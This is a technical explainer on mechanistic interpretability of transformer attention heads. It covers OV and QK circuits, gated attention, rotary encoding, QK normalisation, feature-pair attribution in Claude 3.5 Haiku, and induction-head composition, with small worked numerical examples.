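*Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) calls the OV circuit "the opaque half" of attention. An attention pattern can be plotted and inspected, but a value is a list of numbers, none of which has to mean anything a person could name. Oskin's example is a conventional model with 125 million parameters that continues "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". Projected onto the vocabulary, one MLP unit promotes superlatives and another promotes words such as "hell" and "crime", while the attention heads promote incoherent lists in which "worst" ranks below 44,000th. Elhage and colleagues (2021) drew nearly the opposite contrast between attention and MLP layers.

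Oskin is right that the coordinates of a value have no meaning, and Elhage and colleagues agree that values have no privileged basis. But as we saw, we can scramble the coordinates of every value without changing what the head does, so we can't infer anything about W_OV from their lack of meaning. Suppose we already know a direction d in the residual stream that stands for "the subject is plural". Then W_OV d is exactly what the head writes for each unit of d, before scaling by the attention weight, and it is the same on every text. Because the map is linear, we can compute this for any direction, but we can't learn from linearity alone which directions to try or how the layers that read W_OV d use it.

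The incoherent lists are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they show only what the heads promote directly. A head that prepares information for a later layer could produce an incoherent list and still do something simple. Oskin similarly attributes the problem to reading values in terms of the vocabulary, not to attention itself.

On some tasks, a head's OV circuit is also more informative than its attention pattern. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) looks for heads that retrieve an answer from earlier text. Attention patterns are enough to find heads that copy the answer literally, but methods based on them miss heads that transform what they read. Scoring how much each head's output contributes to the answer's logit finds these heads.

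Oskin's own solution is to train the coordinates to be meaningful. In the simplest design, each value passes through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and a penalty pushes each coordinate toward being near 0 on most tokens and near 1 on the rest. One can then try to name a coordinate by the tokens that switch it on. Across five designs, 44–62% of the coordinates were "selective", meaning they varied with the text and lay within 0.1 of 0 or 1 on more than half of the tokens.

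That is a fairly low standard. When every head used this design with both penalties, 59% of coordinates were selective, but only 0.1% of all values were above 0.9. In a sample from several designs, only about half of the selective coordinates had a clear interpretation. The same model scored 23.1% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 25.4% for the conventional model. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference may be noise.

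In this design, the output is still a weighted sum of the squeezed values, so it can still be split by source position. But because the sigmoid is applied between W_V and W_O, the two no longer combine into one matrix, and the head isn't linear in x even with the pattern fixed.

### Gates in recent models

Many recent models place a nonlinearity in nearly the same spot, for reasons unrelated to legibility. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from the same fact as Elhage and colleagues, that W_V and W_O merge into one low-rank linear map, but treat it as a weakness because it limits what a head can express. They add a gate to address this. The model multiplies x at the reading position by another learned matrix and applies a sigmoid, which gives one number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate of the head's result r_i. It then multiplies each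 coordinate of r_i by its number before applying W_O.

If D_i is the diagonal matrix of gate values at position i, the head's output becomes

h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O D_i W_V x_j.

Freezing the attention pattern no longer makes the output linear in every input vector. The output is still linear in the vectors at other positions, since D_i depends only on x_i, but it is not linear in x_i itself, which affects both the gate and, if the head attends to its own position, the sum.

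Freezing the gate as well makes the head linear again for that run, but the head no longer has one W_OV for all texts. In the example, suppose W_V leaves vectors unchanged and W_O swaps their coordinates. The result before the gate is (0.75, 0.5). A gate of (0.2, 1) turns this into (0.15, 0.5), and the output is (0.5, 0.15). The contribution of "Keys" has shrunk to a fifth. With a gate of (1, 0.2), it would have stayed at 0.75, and the contribution of "usually" would have shrunk instead. An expanded OV matrix computed from the weights alone therefore lists only what the head could move. Finding what it moved in a particular run also requires the gate values, which can be very small. They averaged 0.116 in the main model of Qiu and colleagues.

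*BasisKV* (2026) ran into the same obstacle in compressing models. Its method relies partly on regrouping the value and output weights. A coordinate-by-coordinate gate prevents this regrouping, so the method has to compress the values separately in gated models.

Because the gate acts on each coordinate separately, one can no longer apply an arbitrary rotation to the values and undo it in the output matrix. The values therefore have a privileged basis, as MLP activations do. This may help interpretation, though MLP neurons can be hard to interpret even with a privileged basis.

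Qiu and colleagues also tried a simpler gate, with one number per head at each position, that leaves the algebra almost intact. The number for position i can be multiplied into row i of A, whose weights then add up to less than 1, and W_OV is unchanged. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the simple gate lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.026 to 5.792, and the full gate lowered it to 5.761. The simple gate therefore achieved nearly nine tenths of the full gate's reduction without breaking up W_OV.

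The same holds when a gate multiplies each value by its own number before the weighted sum. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) proves that such a gate is equivalent to a different attention pattern plus an overall scaling. For example, attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 with gates of 0.2 and 1 give products of 0.15 and 0.25, which add up to 0.4. The head therefore behaves as if its weights were 0.375 and 0.625 and its output were multiplied by 0.4.

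Developers have mostly chosen the full gate or something more complicated. According to *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models apply the gate after the weighted sum, and LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that the Qwen models from 3.5 to 3.8 have kept gated attention. *Motif 3* describes a coordinate-by-coordinate gate just before the output matrix, and Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists gated attention in Inkling 2 Mini, released in November 2026. Interpretability researchers have begun to account for the gate. In experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) patches the gated result rather than the plain weighted sum, because W_O receives the gated result.

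In these Qwen models, only every fourth layer uses standard attention. The others use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running memory of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier position. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) gives the equations. At each position, the layer shrinks the memory slightly, looks up the value stored under the current key, and adds a fraction of the difference between the new value and the stored one. It then reads the memory with a query.

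This layer has no softmax and stores no table of weights. But if we record the keys, the queries and the two numbers that control how its memory shrinks and is written to, what the layer reads from memory is again a weighted sum of the values so far. These weights, which can be negative, act as a frozen pattern. So we can still split what the layer reads by source, at least as far as the values.

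Tracing the values back to x is harder. The layer first mixes information from a few neighbouring positions into each value, then applies SiLU, a smooth curve similar to GeLU. It also normalises and gates what it reads from memory before applying W_o, the output matrix. *GatedV* (2026) applies SiLU to the values of ordinary attention heads, which creates the same difficulty. One could also record the curve's effect on each coordinate and hold it constant, but this is the same as freezing the neurons of an MLP layer.

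## How a head decides where to attend: the QK circuit is bilinear, and softmax is not

A head computes its attention weights using W_Q and W_K, which make up its QK circuit (Q for query, K for key). The score this circuit gives to a pair of positions is almost as easy to split up as the head's output. The softmax that turns these scores into weights is harder to split up.

### From two vectors to a weight

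Let x_q be the residual stream at the position that is reading, and x_k the residual stream at a position it could read from. The score is the dot product of the query W_Q x_q and the key W_K x_k:

s = (W_Q x_q)ᵀ (W_K x_k) = x_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_k = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k.

The symbol ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and W_QK is short for W_Qᵀ W_K. As with W_OV, a head with 64 dimensions gives a 768 × 768 matrix of rank at most 64. Most models also divide the score by the square root of the head's size, which we can ignore here. Softmax then gives position k the weight

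A_qk = exp(s_qk) / Σ_j exp(s_qj),

where j runs over all positions up to q.

In the example "Keys usually", x1 is (1, 0) and x2 is (0, 2). Let W_QK have the rows (0, 0) and (0.549, 0). With "usually" as the query, x2ᵀ W_QK is (1.098, 0). Its dot product with x1 is 1.098, or ln 3, and its dot product with x2 is 0. Exponentiating gives 3 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, as before. The one nonzero entry in W_QK makes a query with a large second coordinate attend to keys with a large first coordinate. The reverse doesn't hold, because W_QK is not symmetric.

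The table compares the head's real output at "usually" with what the frozen pattern would give.

| Change | Score of "Keys" | Weights | Real output | Frozen output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ln 3 | 0.75, 0.25 | (0.5, 0.75) | (0.5, 0.75) |
| x1 doubled | 2 ln 3 | 0.9, 0.1 | (0.2, 1.8) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| x2 doubled | 2 ln 3 | 0.9, 0.1 | (0.4, 0.9) | (1, 0.75) |
| Both doubled | 4 ln 3 | 0.99, 0.01 | (0.05, 1.98) | (1, 1.5) |

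The third row is perhaps the strangest, because doubling x2 lowers the contribution of "usually" from 0.5 to 0.4. This doubles the value vector for "usually", but it also doubles the query, which shifts attention towards "Keys". If the attention weights were frozen, the contribution would rise to 1.

The head would be nonlinear even without softmax. If it used its raw scores as weights, doubling x1 would double both the score of "Keys" and its value, so the contribution of "Keys" would quadruple. That product could still be multiplied out into separate terms. Softmax prevents this by making every weight depend on every score in the row.

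### Skip-trigrams and the errors they force

In a one-layer model the head reads embeddings, so, leaving position aside, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E is a table of scores for every pair of vocabulary tokens. Combining this table with the expanded OV matrix gives the token triples that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, such as the earlier example of "keep", "in" and "mind". Any text can lie between the first token and the second.

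The two tables often work together. In many copying heads, the QK circuit attends only to tokens that could plausibly come next. Some heads also handle words that the tokenizer splits inconsistently. "Ralph" is a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one. From "R", such a head attends back to an earlier "Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph".

The QK table takes more care to read than the OV table because softmax only compares scores within a row. A score of 5 may mean strong attention for one destination token and almost none for another. Elhage and colleagues found no clearly right way to put the rows on a common scale.

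The confusion of "keep in mind" with "keep at bay", described in the previous section, arises because the QK and OV circuits are separate tables. If a is the source token, b the destination token and c the predicted token, a head can represent only functions of the form f₁(a, b) × f₂(a, c), where f₁ comes from the QK circuit and f₂ from the OV circuit. Neither factor depends on both b and c. Suppose the head gives "keep" a weight of 0.5 from "in" and 0.4 from "at", and attending fully to "keep" adds 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to that of "bay". From "in", the head then adds 2 to the logit of "mind" and 1.5 to that of "bay". From "at", it adds 1.6 and 1.2, so it still raises "mind" more than "bay".

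| Destination | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| at | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The two rows stay proportional whatever the numbers, so the head favours "mind" over "bay" in both. No single head can produce the ideal table, with large entries only for "in mind" and "at bay", but two heads could, one for each phrase. The direct route from "at" to the logits can also lower "mind", but it does so after every "at", whether or not "keep" came earlier. Elhage and colleagues think this trade-off probably helps the model overall, though they didn't measure how much the errors hurt its predictions.

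### A score as a sum over feature pairs

Beyond the first layer, x holds much more than the embedding of one token, so a table of token pairs is no longer enough. Features can take the place of tokens. If x_q is a sum of feature directions f_i with strengths a_i, and x_k is a sum of directions g_j with strengths b_j, then multiplying out the bilinear form gives

s = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_iᵀ W_QK g_j).

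Each term pairs one feature at the reading position with one at the source. The part in brackets depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text if we ignore position and normalisation, while the strengths of the features vary.

Suppose a head attends from "door" to the subject of "The keys near the door". The numbers below are invented, and each feature's strength is in brackets.

| Query feature | Plural noun (3) | Near the start (1) |
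|---|---|---|
| Verb comes next (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Phrase about place (1) | 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 × (−0.3) = −0.3 |

The score of "keys" is 3.5, and most of it comes from one pair of features. Like a logit, the score splits exactly into terms, but the number of terms grows much faster. With 100 active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 pairs, and a head computes a score for every pair of positions.

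The features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the full formula for this case, which has extra terms that pair a feature on one side with a constant bias on the other, and one term that pairs the two biases. Kamath and colleagues, who call the method QK attribution, also keep an error term for the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce.

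Often several unrelated pairs of features contribute to the same score. Kamath and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Mary Sue and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", which the model continues with "Sue". In the heads responsible for this, "Mary" features in the query interact with features for "token after 'Mary'" in the key, and features for names of aunts and uncles interact with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with names of aunts, contribute little. Each of these heads therefore adds up the results of at least two separate tests, though Kamath and colleagues call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification.

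### Three cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The same group's earlier attribution graphs show how features on one prompt contribute to later features and to the answer. The graphs held attention patterns fixed, so they showed that information had moved between two words but not why a head had attended there. On many prompts, this left out the most important part of the computation.

To fill the gap, Kamath and colleagues first find which heads carried a given connection. For each head, they multiply the attention weight, the strengths of the source and target features, and the amount that the head's OV circuit carries from one feature to the other. They then split the attention scores of the heads with the largest results into contributions from feature pairs. Finally, they steer the model by raising or lowering a feature by hand and observing what happens.

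In the antonym case, the model is given a French sentence that stops just before naming the opposite of "petit" (small), and it answers "grand" (big). The older graph had shown "small" features feeding into "large" features, and the researchers had guessed that some heads reverse meanings. The new analysis found a limited set of heads carrying this connection. Inhibiting "opposite" features on the query side made the model much less likely to answer "grand", and it started to predict "petit" or synonyms such as "faible". Inhibiting "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

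The post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, which is based on OV matrices, reports heads in models of various sizes and designs that map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south". This independently supports the claim that the OV circuit performs the reversal. The evidence that the word "contraire" helps switch such heads on comes from the steering in Haiku.

In the multiple-choice example, the model is asked when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, and it answers B. The older graph showed only that "B" features at the option led to "B" in the answer, which explains little about how the model chose it. According to the new analysis, the heads involved attend to positions with "correct answer" features on the key side. They always have some tendency to do this because of the query-side bias, and a stronger one when the context calls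 for a multiple-choice answer.

Kamath and colleagues tested this by lowering the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, sometimes while also raising them on A or C. The model's answer changed in ways that supported their account. They couldn't fully explain how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the inputs that came from other tokens.

This case also shows why one needs both circuits. The feature that attracts attention ("correct answer") differs from the information the head retrieves ("B"). *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) makes the general point that the features that matter for a head's output need not be the ones that determine its attention scores.

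The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that such features can't be the main mechanism. A model reads from left to right, so if the options come before the question, it cannot mark an option as correct while reading it. Likewise, if the question is which of two rock-paper-scissors hands wins, the model cannot mark the first hand as correct before it reads the second. The author picked three pairings of a Llama 3 model and a question type that had at least 90% accuracy whether the question came first or last. Nearly the same heads contributed most to the answer in both orders.

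The argument from reading order is sound and rules out "correct answer" features as a complete explanation of how models answer multiple-choice questions. The evidence from heads is weaker. An attention score is a sum over many feature pairs, so the same head could respond to "correct answer" when that feature is available and to something else when it isn't. We can't tell these possibilities apart from a list of heads, a limitation acknowledged in the post. Kamath and colleagues placed the question before the answer options and steered the "correct answer" feature directly, though in a different model.

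In the banana case, the model has to say whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and answers "Yes". If the prompt says red, it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the stated colour. Tracing back from either answer led to features on the word "banana", many of them quite generic, and the differences between the two prompts didn't explain the different answers.

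Different heads carried the information in each case. The "concordance heads" attended from "yellow" to "banana", and the "discordance heads" attended from "red" to "banana". Pairs of banana and yellow features raised the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while pairs of banana and red features did the reverse. The OV circuits of the concordance heads then wrote a signal that the property was plausible, and those of the discordance heads wrote a signal that the statement was discordant.

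To test this, the researchers took the yellow prompt and changed only the query-side input to these heads, adding a "red" feature and subtracting a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the model's answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of just one of these heads was also enough to change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" with concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" with discordance heads. The researchers suggest that several checks may have to succeed before the model accepts a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

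The same heads also seem to check sums. For "18+5=23", features for "numbers separated by an interval of 5" at "23" interact with features for "5", again with opposite signs in the two groups. The eigenvalues of W_QK provide evidence that doesn't depend on the feature dictionary. They tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. If W_QK v = λv, the score of v with itself is λ times the squared length of v, so a positive eigenvalue makes a head attend where the query and key sides match along v.

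The banana case best illustrates what freezing the attention pattern leaves out. The QK circuit compares the fruit with its colour, and the attention pattern is the result of that comparison, so an analysis that takes the pattern as given also takes the answer as given.

### Finding the directions without a dictionary

QK attribution depends on a good dictionary of features. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) do without one by comparing pairs of keys that differ in one chosen respect.

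Each query q is paired with a key k⁺ that matches it in the property of interest and a key k⁻ that doesn't, with everything else held constant. Multiplying each entry of q by each entry of a key gives a table, q kᵀ. These tables are averaged over many samples, separately for matching and non-matching keys, and the difference between the two averages is the contrastive covariance.

In a small example, queries and keys have two coordinates, each 1 or −1, and the first represents the property of interest. The query is q = (z, u), the matching key is k⁺ = (z, t) and the non-matching key is k⁻ = (−z, t), with z, u and t random. The top left entry of q kᵀ is z² = 1 for the matching key and −z² = −1 for the other, and all other entries average to zero. Subtracting the second average matrix from the first gives a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), which has rank 1 and picks out the first coordinate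 of both the query and the key.

Real queries and keys don't have such convenient axes, so Lee and colleagues use singular value decomposition, which expresses any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, each pairing one direction on the query side with one on the key side. The number of large pieces shows how many dimensions the property takes up, and their directions show where it lies.

The first test of the method used single heads trained to find the right one of 16 items using two hidden properties, so the correct result was known. The method recovered the number of dimensions of each property as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. Swapping the two properties between the keys of the correct item and another item moved all the attention to the other item, while swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less. When the properties needed more dimensions than the head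 had, the head stored them in superposition and the method no longer recovered the correct number of dimensions for each.

They then studied Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Some heads in these models act as filters. Given a list and a category, such as fruit, they attend to the items in that category. In Llama, each of five categories took up a single dimension. Swapping key coordinates in the resulting five-dimensional subspace moved attention from, say, fruits to animals much more effectively than swapping them in a random one. The swap didn't move all of the attention, so these heads must use something else as well.

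A second experiment used prompts with nine objects in nine labelled boxes, followed by a question about where one object is. A head can find the box by the object's place in the list or by the object's identity. In the heads Lee and colleagues examined in Llama, the place usually took up two or three dimensions and the identity nine or ten. Changing either part of the keys moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it.

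Since the score is linear in the query when the key is fixed, they could also split each score into a part due to place, a part due to identity and a remainder. In their worked example, the split showed the remainder as well as mistakes that the final attention pattern might have hidden, such as a high "place" score for a wrong box.

The method needs no training, and the subspaces it finds clearly affect attention. But researchers have to know in advance which property to look for, so a contrastive covariance can only confirm or measure a property they already suspect. A dictionary can find a pair that nobody thought of, such as "interval of 5" with "5". The remainder shows that something is missing but doesn't identify it.

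### Winning against the other positions

Splitting one score completely into feature pairs still doesn't explain the attention weight. Suppose another word with the same vector as "Keys" came before "usually". The score of "Keys" would still be ln 3 and would come from the same feature pairs. But the exponentials would be 3, 3 and 1, so the weight of "Keys" would fall from 0.75 to 0.43.

Conversely, if a feature pair adds 2 to the score of every position, the attention weights don't change. The pair would appear near the top of a list of contributions but explain nothing about where the head attends.

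Part of this problem has an exact solution. Dividing one weight by another cancels the sum in the softmax, so

A_qk / A_qj = exp(s_qk − s_qj).

The ratio of two attention weights depends only on the difference between their scores, and that difference is again a sum over feature pairs. A pair that adds 1 more to the score of "keys" than to the score of "door" multiplies the ratio of their weights by about 2.7. We can therefore explain why a head attended to one word and not another by subtracting one word's list of contributions from the other's. This gets unwieldy when there are thousands of other words, and a pair may matter only because it lowers a competing word's score. Kamath and colleagues can see such negative contributions but have to look for them by hand.

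*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with the competition between positions. Its method, ACC++, applies singular value decomposition to W_QK and splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components. Each combination of a component and a singular direction is a candidate cause. The method ranks candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight after softmax, then removes them one at a time, recomputing the weight after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold. A candidate counts as important only if it raises the chosen position's score relative to the scores of other positions.

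An earlier version had replaced softmax with a linear approximation. On a task where Gemma-2 2B has to name the person who receives something, the new version reduced the average circuit from 7,086 connections to 215. Part of the reduction came from the finer candidates, which Franco and colleagues introduced at the same time. Short descriptions written by a language model fitted 63% of the remaining signals in GPT-2 Small better than chance, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. So even a small set of causes for an attention weight can be hard to describe.

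Further training can also reduce the competition. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave each head a switch for every pair of positions and penalised the model for leaving switches on. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model ended up using 0.44% of its attention connections, while its loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. This leaves much less to explain, but an explanation of the retrained model may not apply to the original.

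### A different matrix for every distance

The formula x_qᵀ W_QK x_k depends on word order only through the position information in x_q and x_k. The 2021 models added position vectors when computing queries and keys, and a few heads in the one-layer models attended mainly by relative position, for instance to the current or previous token. Most recent models use rotary encoding instead, which changes the formula.

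Rotary encoding groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the position. Rotating the query by its position and the key by its own leaves a net rotation that depends only on the distance between them. In the notation of *AdaRoPE* (2026), with the query at position i and the key at position j, the score is q_iᵀ R_{j−i} k_j (again without the scaling), so the effective matrix is

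W_Qᵀ R_{j−i} W_K.

Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0) before rotation, and the angle is 30 degrees per position. Their score is 1 at distance 0, 0 at distance 3, and −1 at distance 6. A head has many such pairs of coordinates, which rotate at different speeds. With the usual settings and 64 dimensions, the fastest pair completes a turn in about six positions and the slowest in about 47,000. A head can use the fast pairs to attend to the previous word, and the slow ones to match content almost regardless of distance.

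A head therefore has a separate W_QK for each distance between tokens. This makes it harder to summarise a head from its weights, because the same pair of features may raise the attention score at distance 2 and lower it at distance 5. Tracing is barely affected, since the distance between two given tokens is known and the score for that pair is still exactly bilinear. Franco and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, one can move the rotation into the token vectors and keep a single W_QK per head.

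Rotary encoding doesn't change the OV circuit. A head may attend to a word because it is three positions back, but W_OV transforms that word's vector in the same way at any distance. *RoVE* (2026) describes a variant that rotates the values as well, which makes W_OV depend on distance too. Such a head is still linear when its attention pattern is frozen.

### The lengths of queries and keys

In the running example, doubling x1 changed the attention weights because it doubled the key. (In a real model, layer normalisation would cancel a doubling of the whole vector, but adding to one part of it can still make the key longer.) Many recent models, including OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, remove this effect with query-key normalisation. They divide each query and each key by its own root mean square, which measures the typical size of its entries, and then multiply the entries by fixed learned weights.

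The fixed weights fold into W_Q and W_K. As the formulas in *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) show, this leaves one number per head for each query and one for each key, and the score becomes

s = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k / (m_q m_k).

Like σ in layer normalisation, m_q and m_k depend on the input, and one can record them on one run and hold them constant. The contributions of the feature pairs then add up exactly to the score for that run, but deleting a feature would also change m_q or m_k. The query's m_q scales all the scores in a row, so it makes attention sharper or flatter without changing which position scores highest, while the key's m_k differs between positions and can change their order.

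Normalisation makes the frozen account correct for some changes. W_QK in the example can come from a head of size 1 with W_Q = (0, 0.549) and W_K = (1, 0). The query at "usually" is 1.098, and the keys are 1 and 0. Normalisation changes the query to 1 and leaves the keys unchanged, so the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. Doubling x1 doubles the first key, but normalisation brings it back to 1, so the weights stay the same. *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (2026) calls this property scale invariance. Changes in a key's direction still alter the weights, and keys in a head of realistic size can point in many directions.

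The lengths that normalisation removes carry information. In *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026) took models with 190 million parameters and swapped the lengths of keys between texts without changing their directions. This raised the loss by 0.188 in a standard model and by 0.00012 in a model with query-key normalisation. Standard models therefore use the length of a key to mark how strongly a token should attract attention, and an explanation based only on matching directions would miss this.

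Tao and colleagues want to keep this information while preventing queries and keys from growing too large. Their design, QK-MAP, passes x through learned sine and cosine functions before applying W_Q and W_K. It achieved a lower validation loss than both standard attention and query-key normalisation at five model sizes from 190 million to 7 billion parameters. It would affect tracing much more than normalisation does. The score is bilinear in the sines and cosines but not in x, so splitting x into features no longer splits the score. Recording one number per query and key wouldn't restore the split, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, as it does in an MLP layer.

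## Following information through several heads

In a model with several attention layers, most heads read vectors that earlier heads have already changed. Elhage and colleagues handle this by multiplying out the layers, so that the logits become a sum with one term for each route from the tokens to the output. This is called path expansion. A one-layer attention-only model is a product of three steps, with the tokens t entering on the right:

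(Id ⊗ W_U)(Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h)(Id ⊗ W_E) t.

The Id in the middle bracket is the route that bypasses the layer. Multiplying out gives the sum we met with the OV circuit. A second layer adds another bracket of the same form, and the expansion becomes

(Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_U W_OV^h W_E + Σ_h2 Σ_h1 A^h2 A^h1 ⊗ W_U W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1 W_E) t.

The middle sum runs over the heads of both layers, and the last runs over every pair of an earlier head h1 and a later head h2. With 12 heads per layer, there are 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms. The logits are linear in t only if we freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors of layer normalisation.

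### Three kinds of composition

An earlier head's output can feed into a later head's values, keys or queries. Elhage and colleagues call these V-, K- and Q-composition.

V-composition gives the pair terms above. Suppose two heads each attend only to the previous token. The earlier head copies information from position 1 to position 2, and the later head moves it to position 3, so the row of A^h2 A^h1 for position 3 has a 1 at position 1. The two OV matrices also multiply into a single matrix, W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1. The pair therefore has an attention pattern whose rows sum to 1 and an OV matrix of rank at most 64, like an ordinary head, and Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. They often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, possibly because virtual heads already do this. Virtual heads might also suit small tasks that don't need a whole head, such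 as tracking whether a passage is in the past tense.

K- and Q-composition change where the later head attends. Its score is still x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, but each x is now an embedding plus the outputs of 12 earlier heads, so the score has 13 × 13 terms. One term pairs the two embeddings. In 12 terms only the key side comes from an earlier head, in another 12 only the query side does, and in the remaining 144 both do. The terms add up exactly to the score, but the score then goes through softmax, so we can't replace the two heads with a virtual head, although we can for V-composition.

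### How an induction head works

In the small two-layer models of 2021, composition mainly produced induction heads. After "A B … A", where A and B can be any two tokens, an induction head raises the logit of B. A head in a one-layer model can't do this in general, because it reads only embeddings, and the embedding of B doesn't indicate which token came before it. At best, it can copy tokens that often follow A in the training text.

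In the text "A B C A", a previous-token head in the first layer attends one position back and writes the identity of the token it finds there. At B it writes prev(A), a vector that stands for "the previous token was A" and lies in a different part of the stream from the embeddings. In the second layer, the induction head's QK circuit gives a high score when the token at the reading position matches the previous-token vector at the source, so the head attends from the last A to B. In the table below, a match adds 5 to the score.

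| Source | Stream after the first layer | Score from the last A | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a | 0 | 0.007 |
| B | b + prev(A) | 5 | 0.98 |
| C | c + prev(B) | 0 | 0.007 |
| A | a + prev(C) | 0 | 0.007 |

Finally, the induction head's OV circuit copies the token the head attends to. If full attention to a token raises that token's logit by 4, the logit of B rises by 3.9 and those of A and C barely change.

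This is K-composition, because the previous-token head's output is in the key. The example also shows why the two heads don't merge into a virtual head. If the previous-token head wrote half as much, B's score would fall to 2.5, but its weight only from 0.98 to 0.80. If it wrote nothing, all four weights would be 0.25. In a virtual head, halving the earlier output would halve the result.

When the current token hasn't occurred before, the induction heads attend to a special token at the start of the text and do nothing. Some two-layer models also have a head that attends slightly further back than the previous token, which presumably lets induction heads match more than one token at a time.

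### Checking the account

Elhage and colleagues tested the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one. This is strong evidence for what the heads do, because learned knowledge of which words go together could not have helped.

The weights provide evidence about how induction heads do this. If the account is right, the K-composition term should match a token with itself and the OV circuit should copy, so both matrices should have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads were at the positive extreme on both measures. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, but that didn't guarantee the result, because a matrix can be large without having positive eigenvalues, and the selection didn't involve the OV circuits.

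*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* also tests whether virtual heads matter. A virtual head exists only as a term in the expansion, so it can't simply be switched off. The paper instead runs the model several times with the attention patterns frozen. The first of these runs saves each head's output without adding it to the stream, which leaves only the direct route to the logits. The next run adds the saved outputs, which brings in every route through a single head, and a further run brings in routes through pairs of heads. The change in prediction loss between successive runs measures what routes of each length contribute.

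The pairs of heads contributed little, and the most important single heads were in the second layer. This result covers only V-composition. The frozen attention patterns already contain the effects of Q- and K-composition, so the contribution credited to single second-layer heads includes the benefit of induction.

A diagram in the original analysis wrongly showed significant composition with only one first-layer head, the previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues had measured the strength of K-composition by the size of W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1 relative to the sizes of the two matrices, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Their software saved time by reordering the product, which leaves the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged but can change the size. For example, if P has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and R has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), then PR has size 1 but RP is zero.

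In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic mechanism still holds, but composition in this model is not as simple as claimed.

### Aunt Sally in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An earlier attribution graph had shown only that "Sally" features at the first mention fed directly into the answer.

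Splitting the attention scores into feature pairs revealed two steps. At "Sally", a group of heads attends to the preceding "Aunt" and writes that the previous token was "Aunt". Most of their score comes from pairing "first name" features in the query with "title preceding name" features in the key. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend back to "Sally", partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle, and copy "Sally" to that position. This is K-composition again, although the match is broader than in the two-layer models.

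To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the keys of the heads involved. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, so later heads seem to compensate for those that stop attending.

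The analysis does not account for position, which might matter if the text mentioned several aunts. The heads in the first step may therefore be a mix of previous-token heads, as defined in 2021, and heads that link names to titles.

### The indirect-object circuit of 2022

The best-known attempt to trace a longer chain of heads is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. The study examined how the model continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the correct name to the other name 99.3% of the time, and the correct name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average.

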